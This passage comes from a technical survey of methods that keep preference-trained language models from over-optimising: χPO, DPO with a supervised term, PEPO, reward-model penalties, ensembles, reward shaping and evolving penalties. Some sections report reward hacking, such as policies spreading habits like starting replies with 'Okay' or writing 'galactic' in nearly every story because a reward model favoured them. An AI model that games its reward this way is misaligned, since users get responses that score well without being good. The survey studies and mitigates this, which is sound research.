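| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, χPO is too cautious and does worse than the KL penalty. Its advantage is that a small $\beta$ is safe.

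The guarantee rests on a cancellation. The reward error can inflate the learned value of a policy by at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, while the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to $C$. For every value of $C$,

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,C \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

so the policy cannot gain much by moving to badly covered responses. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because for a policy that always produces one response it is only $\beta\log C$.

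Let $J$ be the average true reward, $\pi^*$ any comparison policy and $\hat\pi$ the trained policy. With a suitable $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent, $V$ bounds the difference between any two implicit rewards, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The suitable $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. With a default choice, the bound contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, so for a coefficient of 100 the same guarantee takes 100 times as many pairs. The factor $e^{2R}$ is another effect of saturation. At $R = 6$ it is about 160,000, which makes the bound useless for datasets of ordinary size.

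The χPO loss contains only labelled responses, so it does not itself penalise a large ratio on any other response. The theorem instead assumes that implicit rewards differ by at most $V$ across all responses, labelled or not. With the new link, this assumption limits every ratio to about $V/\beta$. Clipping the gaps of the training pairs does not enforce that limit on other responses.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o was the judge, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

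| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With a standard $\beta$ and a single pass, the two methods perform equally within the error. χPO is much more robust to a small $\beta$ and to long training, although it still lost 8 points by the fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$. It also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$, so some of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation.

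### The supervised term as a defence against the worst reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use pessimism to derive the supervised term that developers often add to DPO. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still explains the labels:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}.$$

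Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labels, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Lowering a response's reward can increase $\mathcal{L}$ only if the response is labelled. The objective includes a baseline because the labels determine only differences between rewards.

The derivation then takes three steps. First, exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the familiar optimum $\pi_r$, and the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves

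$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

Next, write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. The normalising constants cancel, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Finally, drop the frozen reference policy and put the trainable policy in the place of $\pi_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

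If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second term is the usual supervised loss.

With one label for A over B, this term adds $6.9\,\eta\beta$ to the loss of the earlier zero-loss policy that gives A a probability of only 0.001, and almost nothing to the loss of a policy that nearly always produces A. The term does not limit the gap between A and B, which still grows without bound.

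Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against a policy the data cover well shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. As in pessimistic distillation, swapping the maximum and minimum requires a convexity condition, which holds if the class of reward functions contains the weighted averages of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not satisfy this condition.

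Huang and colleagues show how training can fail without this condition. In the four-response example, the two reward functions lead to policies that agree on the probabilities of the adequate and the poor response. Neither the labels nor the supervised term can distinguish these policies, so training may still pick the one that favours the lucky response. In the original order, the policy is chosen before the reward function. A policy that favours either rare response is then evaluated with the function that gives that response a reward of zero, so the best policy favours the adequate response. Adding the average of the two functions to the class would also solve the problem, because both rare responses would then have a learned reward of only ½.

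The measured gains are small. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Gemma model of about 7 billion parameters with $\eta = 0.005$. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 23.3% for Mistral and 15.5% for Gemma, compared with 21.2% and 15.4% under DPO. The preferred responses did keep a clearly higher probability than under DPO. In the earlier experiments by Im and colleagues, adding a supervised term lowered DPO's win rates, so the benefit is not dependable.

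### PEPO

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain pessimism from disagreement between several policies. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part, starting from the same reference policy, with the loss $-\log\sigma(m + \lambda)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward gap and $\lambda$ is a positive shift.
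3. When answering a prompt, score each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, and rescale the scores so that they sum to one.

The exact version of the third step first applies a correction for each policy and prompt, so that the implicit rewards share a common zero point. The result is the KL-penalised optimum for the lowest of the $L$ implicit rewards.

Suppose three policies assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28 to a familiar response, and 0.60, 0.02 and 0.05 to an unfamiliar one. The averages are similar, at 0.28 and 0.22. PEPO uses the minimum, which is 0.25 for the familiar response and 0.02 for the unfamiliar one, so it produces the familiar response about 12 times as often. Taking the minimum would not remove an error that all the policies shared, such as a bias towards long answers.

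The shift $\lambda$ makes each policy more conservative. In the theory, its size depends on the number of labels, and it in effect adds two comparisons that the response lost. For the 8-of-10 pair, this lowers the target from 1.39 to 0.69, the log-odds of 8/12. In practice, Barla and colleagues use a constant shift of 0.1, which lowers the target only to 1.33. With one label, the gap still has no finite limit. They saw little difference when they varied the shift, and they regard the minimum over policies as the main source of pessimism.

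Their theorem covers the tabular setting, which has finitely many prompts and responses and a separate probability for each combination. With $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses and $N$ pairs, the shortfall against a comparison policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. The coefficient $C^*$ measures coverage by the policy that really generated the data, and the method does not need to know that policy. A second bound shrinks as $1/N$ and is better when $\beta$ is large.

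This guarantee is far from the conditions of language model training. A language model has so many possible responses that the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the bound meaningless. The theorem also requires

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac72\log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

policies, which is 19 for a single prompt with three responses at 95% confidence. The experiments used two to four.

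The proof also has flaws. It requires low estimates of both the gap for A over B and the gap for B over A, but within one policy each is the negative of the other, so lowering one raises the other. It assumes that the gap for a pair nobody compared takes its lowest possible value, although the loss does not constrain that gap. Taking the minimum over policies may still provide enough caution, but the published argument does not establish this.

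The experiments are more encouraging. Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 34B on UltraFeedback. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters compared each result with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. On all the base models, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped significantly. PEPO's rose and levelled off once there were enough policies, three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. More policies than that lowered the win rate of Zephyr and Mistral, because each policy had less data. For Yi 34B, Barla and colleagues plot the curve and describe PEPO's performance as convincing. They tabulate win rates at each method's best epoch for two models:

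| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs, because the experiments used a single random seed. With three policies and the same batch size, each PEPO policy makes only a third as many updates per epoch as DPO does, so the flat curves may partly reflect a delay in the decline instead of its prevention.

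### When nobody knows which policy wrote the data

χPO measures rarity against the reference policy, which makes sense only if that policy generated the training responses. Developers often use other data. In UltraFeedback, a pool of models including GPT-4 wrote the responses, and a developer cannot compute the probability that GPT-4 would give to a response.

Barla and colleagues show the effect with three responses, one of which is best by 0.5 units of reward. The data policy produced this best response 93% of the time. When the reference policy matched the data policy, both χPO and PEPO did better than DPO. They then used a reference policy that gave the best response a probability of only 0.00025, with $\beta = 0.001$. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data, but χPO failed to find it. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 4,000 relative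 to this reference policy, so its chi-squared penalty is 2.0, four times the gain in reward. Even with perfectly known rewards, the χPO optimum would choose the best response only about 12% of the time.

The mismatch in this test is extreme. χPO still did better than DPO with a supervised term when tested on UltraFeedback, where χPO's guarantee does not apply either.

Barla and colleagues argue that Liu and colleagues' method also relies on knowing the data policy, because the data must cover the baseline. This seems a smaller problem for the supervised term than for χPO, because the loss needs only samples from the baseline, not their probabilities, and the preferred responses in the dataset are such samples. The convexity condition is the more serious weakness of Liu and colleagues' method.

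### What caution costs

| Method | Extra training | Extra work per response | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Almost none | None | General policies, if the reference policy generated the data |
| DPO with a supervised term | Almost none | None | Convex reward classes, if the data cover the baseline |
| PEPO | Little, but several policies to store | One pass through the model for each policy | Finite tables, any data policy |

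χPO is a one-line change, but it exponentiates the log-ratio of a whole response. A rise of 20 nats becomes a term of 485 million, so clipping matters in practice. The supervised term uses log-probabilities that DPO computes anyway, and its main cost is one more setting to tune.

PEPO limits the computation needed for training by giving each policy a separate small adapter, a set of extra weights amounting to 0.5% to 1.5% of the model, on top of a shared frozen network. One epoch on the Llama model took 3.6 hours for a single policy and 0.9 hours for four policies on four GPUs, so the total computation was about the same.

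Generating text is the slow part of PEPO. Exact sampling draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. As training went on, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and answering and scoring the 805 test prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. The main experiments therefore took the minimum separately for each token, which cut the time to 1.25 hours. PEPO also produces several policies and a rule for combining them, rather than a single model that could be trained further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

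## Regularising a separately trained reward model

Most of the methods so far regularise the policy. Developers who train a separate reward model can also regularise that model, or correct its scores while the policy learns from them.

### Where developers still use preference reward models

By 2026, reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming mostly relied on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs tests on the code. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that preference reward models are still valuable for open-ended tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

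The main alternative for such tasks is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and even experts can struggle to apply one consistently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model responses with the same rubric.

### How the scores inflate

A reward model usually computes a score by multiplying the network's final hidden state $h$, a long vector, by a weight vector $a$. The reward gap for a pair is therefore

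$$m = a\cdot(h_w - h_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss can widen this gap by lengthening $a$ or by moving the hidden states apart. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, show that it mostly moves the hidden states apart. The gradient on $a$ has length $\sigma(-m)\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$. Early in training the hidden states are close together, and later the logistic factor is small, so $a$ never changes much. In all four models they tested, the length of $a$ stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states grew throughout training and varied increasingly from pair to pair.

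A separately trained reward model's scores can grow more freely than DPO's implicit rewards. In DPO, the implicit reward of a preferred response has a ceiling because the response's probability can't exceed 1, and any probability that one response gains has to come from others. A reward model's scores have no such constraint, so the preferred response's score can rise and the rejected response's score can fall without limit. However, inflated scores don't affect generated text until someone trains a policy on them or uses them to select responses.

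Even then, uniform inflation is easy to correct. Doubling every score has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as halving $\beta$, so a developer can compensate by doubling $\beta$. Uneven inflation is more harmful. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, the third response's best-fitting score is infinitely far above the others, and a policy trained on the scores will choose it.

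### Penalties on the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds the squared average score of a batch of $n$ pairs to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) + r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

The formula penalises only the average score, although the paper describes it as a penalty on extreme scores. Scores of +50 and −50 average to zero and incur no penalty, so the best-fitting score gap for a pair with one label is still infinite. Differentiating the formula gives every response in the batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch average, whereas the paper gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score.

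The gradient in the paper belongs to a different penalty, on the squares of the scores:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})^2 + r(x_i,y_{l,i})^2\big].$$

This version does limit the gap. On an isolated pair with one label, the two scores end up equally far from zero on opposite sides, and the gap $m$ satisfies $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m/2$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, every such pair has a gap of 3.9, however strong the preference. The 8-of-10 pair with all ten labels has a gap of 1.34, slightly below the target of 1.39.

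*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning, the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, $\lambda(r_w + r_l)^2$. It pulls their mean towards zero but also leaves the difference between them unconstrained.

Sum-to-zero regularisation nevertheless made the lengths of the trained models' hidden states vary less and kept them in a similar range on unseen data. One possible reason is that a batch's average score depends on which prompts are in it. The expected penalty therefore includes the variance of the pairs' average scores, divided by $n$, which pulls the scores for different prompts towards a common level.

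Hong, Lee and colleagues first tested the method by training on 51,200 pairs labelled by a gold reward model. Unfamiliar writing styles were the main difficulty. One plain Bradley-Terry model had a rank correlation with the gold model of 0.705 on new prompts, but this fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. The sum-to-zero models agreed best with the gold model on all four test sets, which combined seen and unseen prompts with seen and unseen response sources.

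A more drastic remedy, dividing each gap by $\sqrt{r_w^2 + r_l^2}$, did worse than the plain loss in every case. The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores, but the normalised gap cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so the model can't predict a preference with probability above about 80%.

They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on public preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, where the hard pairs differ only subtly in quality.

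| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on easy pairs and raised it on hard ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong, Lee and colleagues consider this a good trade because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform.

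### A Bayesian objective with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, published in February, have the reward model predict a distribution over the preference probability $z$ instead of a single value. The distribution is a Beta distribution $q$, whose mean is $\sigma(m)$ and whose width depends on a second output of the network, a confidence score. For a label in favour of the first response, the loss is

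$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log z] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big).$$

The first term rewards predicting the label, and the second penalises departures from the uniform distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$.

The best $q$ is proportional to the uniform distribution times $z^{1/\lambda}$, which is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+1/\lambda,\,1)$. The odds implied by its mean are $1+1/\lambda$ to 1, so the gap settles at

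$$m = \log\left(1+\frac1\lambda\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap settles at 2.40 for every pair with one label. When annotators disagree, the loss is equivalent to treating the pair as if it had ten labels and adding one more on each side. For the 8-of-10 pair, the odds become 9 to 3 and the gap settles at 1.10.

The finite optimum, which the paper presents as a guarantee against over-optimisation of the reward model, guarantees a finite reward gap, but the size of that gap does not depend on how strong the preference is. The reward model is given $N$ example comparisons before it scores a response, and one version of the loss divides $\lambda$ by $N$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target gap then rises from 2.4 with one example to 5.1 with 16, however strongly annotators prefer one response to the other.

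The KL term made the model follow its examples more closely. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the preference in a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choice on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model, 0.25 for the Bayesian model without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed $\lambda$ and 0.10 with $\lambda$ divided by $N$. This test measures only choices, so it doesn't show whether the reward gaps were the right size.

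### Ordinal labels need a penalty too

Ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" can give a pair a finite target even with a single label. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, published in March, divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each rating. If the interval for a pair's rating runs from $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_2 - m) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - m)\big].$$

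With fixed thresholds, this is lowest at the midpoint of the interval. For example, if "better" covers gaps from 1 to 2, the target is 1.5.

In practice nobody knows the thresholds, so the model learns them along with the rewards, and score inflation returns. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any factor above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds.

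This penalty ensures a finite solution for the middle ratings but not for the top one, although the paper claims a finite solution without making this exception. The interval for the top rating has no upper end. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the highest threshold, and it keeps falling as the gap $m$ grows, so an isolated pair with the top rating still has no finite target.

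In 12 comparisons, covering three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the main version of the method was more accurate than all three simpler ways of using ratings (margins, scaled losses and soft labels) about half the time. Its advantage over the plain Bradley-Terry loss was clearer. After eight passes over the data, the plain model ranked 433 benchmark pairs wrongly, with an average score gap of 3.8 and some gaps as large as 20. A gap of 20 implies that only one annotator in 485 million would disagree with the ranking. The ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The gaps may be smaller partly because the threshold penalty discourages all large scores, not only those on wrongly ranked pairs.

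### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the labels during training. Each pass over the data has two steps:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels, which start as 0 or 1.
2. Move each label a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the probability that the updated model predicts.

For an isolated pair, let $p$ be the initial share of labels for A, $s$ the current average label and $\eta$ the step size of the reward update, which is proportional to the number of comparisons. For small steps,

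$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\,\big(s - \sigma(m)\big), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \kappa\,\big(\sigma(m) - s\big).$$

The quantity $m/\eta + s/\kappa$ therefore stays constant. Training comes to rest when $s = \sigma(m)$, which gives

$$m = \frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,\big(p - \sigma(m)\big).$$

The logistic loss with a squared penalty on the gap has the same minimum, and the penalty is weaker for pairs with more comparisons. If $\eta/\kappa$ is 100, the gap for the 8-of-10 pair settles at 1.31. If $\eta/\kappa$ is 1, the gap for a pair with a single label settles at 0.40.

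According to the paper's theorem, the gap always returns to zero eventually, so the method would depend on stopping in time. But the equations behind the theorem move dissenting annotators' labels towards the opposite of the model's prediction, whereas the published algorithm moves all labels for a pair towards the same prediction.

In the three-response example, the first response's score rises to about ½ and the second's falls to about −½. The third's hardly moves from its starting value of zero, so the first response ends up with the highest score even if the single comparison went the wrong way. The method is only mildly pessimistic, however, because the third response, which has barely been tested, still scores higher than the second, which annotators have shown to be poor.

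Zhu and colleagues also tested a more explicitly pessimistic method, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated score. It did not help in their simulation, where scores had no upper limit, because subtracting a finite margin from an infinite estimate leaves it infinite.

For reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes with the standard method, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged.

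### More accurate reward models and better policies

A reward model can do worse on held-out pairs and still produce a better policy. Hong, Tang and Wang trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems using their Bayesian reward model with eight examples. The policy solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4% when a standard Bradley-Terry model supplied the reward and 50.4% when a program that checked the answers supplied it. On RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, the Bayesian model with eight examples judged 58.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for the Bradley-Terry model.

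The gain is weak evidence for the finite optimum. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the policy scored only 50.2% with stronger regularisation ($\lambda = 0.5$). The reward was also a product of the model's two outputs, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Sum-to-zero regularisation had a clearer effect on the length of the policy's responses than on their quality. The policy trained on the regularised reward model gave responses that were 39% shorter on average than those of a policy trained on the plain reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4%. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 7%, but the difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the benchmark's sampling error. The plain reward model was a published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results.

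In a smaller experiment with a gold reward model, gold reward levelled off in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the penalty. Gold reward also kept rising with iterative data smoothing, whereas with the standard reward model it started to fall after a few thousand steps. Zhu and colleagues had stopped training both reward models at their lowest validation loss, so smoothing helped more than early stopping of the reward model alone. The ordinal study did not train any policies.

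Regularisers that work on familiar prompts may fail on others. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. One existing method, which adds a text-generation loss to the reward model's training, raised the gold reward in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n sampling. Another, which learns separate scores for quality and length, did the opposite.

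Their own reward model has two outputs on a shared network. The first learns from preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second uses a squared-error loss to learn to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Policies trained with this model earned the highest gold rewards in both settings, even when only the first output supplied the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss on that output still has no finite target, so the benefit probably comes from training the shared network on the ratings.

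### Ensembles and their shared errors

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores while the policy trains. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

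The mean offers limited protection, because a single member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The third option, which penalises disagreement between members, is sensitive to the scale of the scores, since doubling them all quadruples the penalty but only doubles the mean.

As with PEPO's ensemble of policies, none of these rules can correct an error that all the members share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 1. The average error of $k$ models then has variance $1 + 1/k$, which is 2 for one model and 1.2 for five, but never falls below 1.

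In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels and compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several kinds of it persisted because all the members made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (May 2026) proves that ensembles mitigate reward hacking when their members are unbiased. It also explains that models fine-tuned from the same base may develop correlated errors, which the ensemble can't remove.

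Ensembles also take more compute, because every extra member has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a larger gold model, this achieved a similar gold reward to three separate models. Sharing almost the whole network probably also makes shared errors more likely.

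### Bounded rewards

Reward shaping transforms the scores before the policy sees them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each response with $M$ reference responses to the same prompt and uses

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref},j}\big).$$

This is the average probability, according to the reward model, that annotators would prefer the response to a reference response. The change resembles the step from DPO to IPO.

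The shaped reward lies between 0 and 1 and barely rises once the gap is large, so inflating a score further adds little reward. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can raise the log-odds of one response over another by at most 10 nats relative to the reference policy.

However, shaping preserves the order of the scores. With a single reference response, a worthless response with the highest score still gets the highest shaped reward. The method reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores but doesn't correct the reward model's errors that produce them.

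### Penalties that evolve during training

Baldo and colleagues correct specific errors as the policy discovers them. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It describes at most one new habit, which joins a list of active penalties.
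3. A smaller model checks every new response against the list.
4. Penalties that no longer apply to any sampled response leave the list.

The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, a habit that earns more than 0.5 from the reward model is still worthwhile for the policy.

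They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks and measured quality on outside benchmarks.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

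The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but did not eliminate it. The reward model's own scores were lower with the penalties, at 0.92 compared with 1.00 for counselling and 10.9 compared with 12.2 for creative writing.

Without penalties, harmless habits spread until they became a problem. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the source of the story prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

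The method can detect a habit only after it has appeared in several responses, and checking every response adds computation to training. Baldo and colleagues therefore tested whether they could repair the reward model instead. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring response that showed none of the discovered habits and another response that showed at least one. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000 examples.

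Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on the counselling benchmark first improved and then declined, as before. Adding the evolving penalties again improved the results, and most of the habits the penalties targeted were new.

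## When the Bradley-Terry model or the reference policy is wrong

Target gaps are useful only if a single set of rewards can produce all of them at once. Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer response A to response B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each target gap is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08. But for any reward, the gaps around such a loop add up to zero:

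$$\big[r(A)-r(B)\big]+\big[r(B)-r(C)\big]+\big[r(C)-r(A)\big]=0.$$

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

Each annotator behind such a cycle may be consistent. Three equal-sized groups that rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce these shares. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests the same explanation for cycles in the choices of language models, which often serve as annotators.

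Wills and colleagues point out that preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model requires 94% to prefer A to C. If only 80% prefer A to C, every target gap is 1.39. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting gaps are 0.97, 0.97 and 1.94. The gap between A and C therefore overshoots its target by 0.55, even with unlimited accurate labels and the loss at its minimum.

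Uneven attention could cause this pattern even if everyone agreed on the true rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that the log-odds fit a reward only if they sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, and that otherwise the best-fitting reward can reverse the true ranking. Even when the sums are zero, the reward may not be a good one. For example, a habitual liking for concise answers keeps the sums at zero because it acts like a reward itself.

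### Two groups and one reward

Suppose that 60% of annotators give A, B and C rewards of 6, 3 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 6 and 3. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the whole population does not:

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Target gap | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| B and C | 95% | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| A and C | 62% | 0.48 | 1.16 |

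The fitted reward puts B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited labels and a reward that can be set independently for each response, the fit ranks responses by their Borda score. This is the average share of annotators who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. At the minimum of the loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its Borda score. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score. Here B's score is 69%, A's is 60% and C's is 21%.

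Regularisers then keep the policy at this compromise. Implicit rewards also assign one number to each response, so DPO with accurate soft labels converges to the gaps in the last column, and reward model distillation reproduces them. IPO uses the average win rate itself as the reward, so it also favours B.

Choosing B is defensible because neither group ranks it last and its average reward is 4.2, compared with 3.6 for A. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics say this rewards blandness.

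The rule's dependence on which responses happen to be in the dataset is harder to defend. If the data contained four equally good wordings of B, each would win only half its comparisons with the others. B's average win rate would drop to 57.6%, and A would win with 58.2%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Developers often replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which puts A first. In this example, the majority labels also make every best-fitting gap infinite because they form a consistent ranking.

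Collecting more pairwise labels would not reveal the groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. For instance, the two-thirds cycle could come from three groups with consistent preferences, or from one group whose members each follow the cycle in two thirds of their choices.

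### What the false assumption costs

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the model by their triangle-curl. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, and draw three responses independently:

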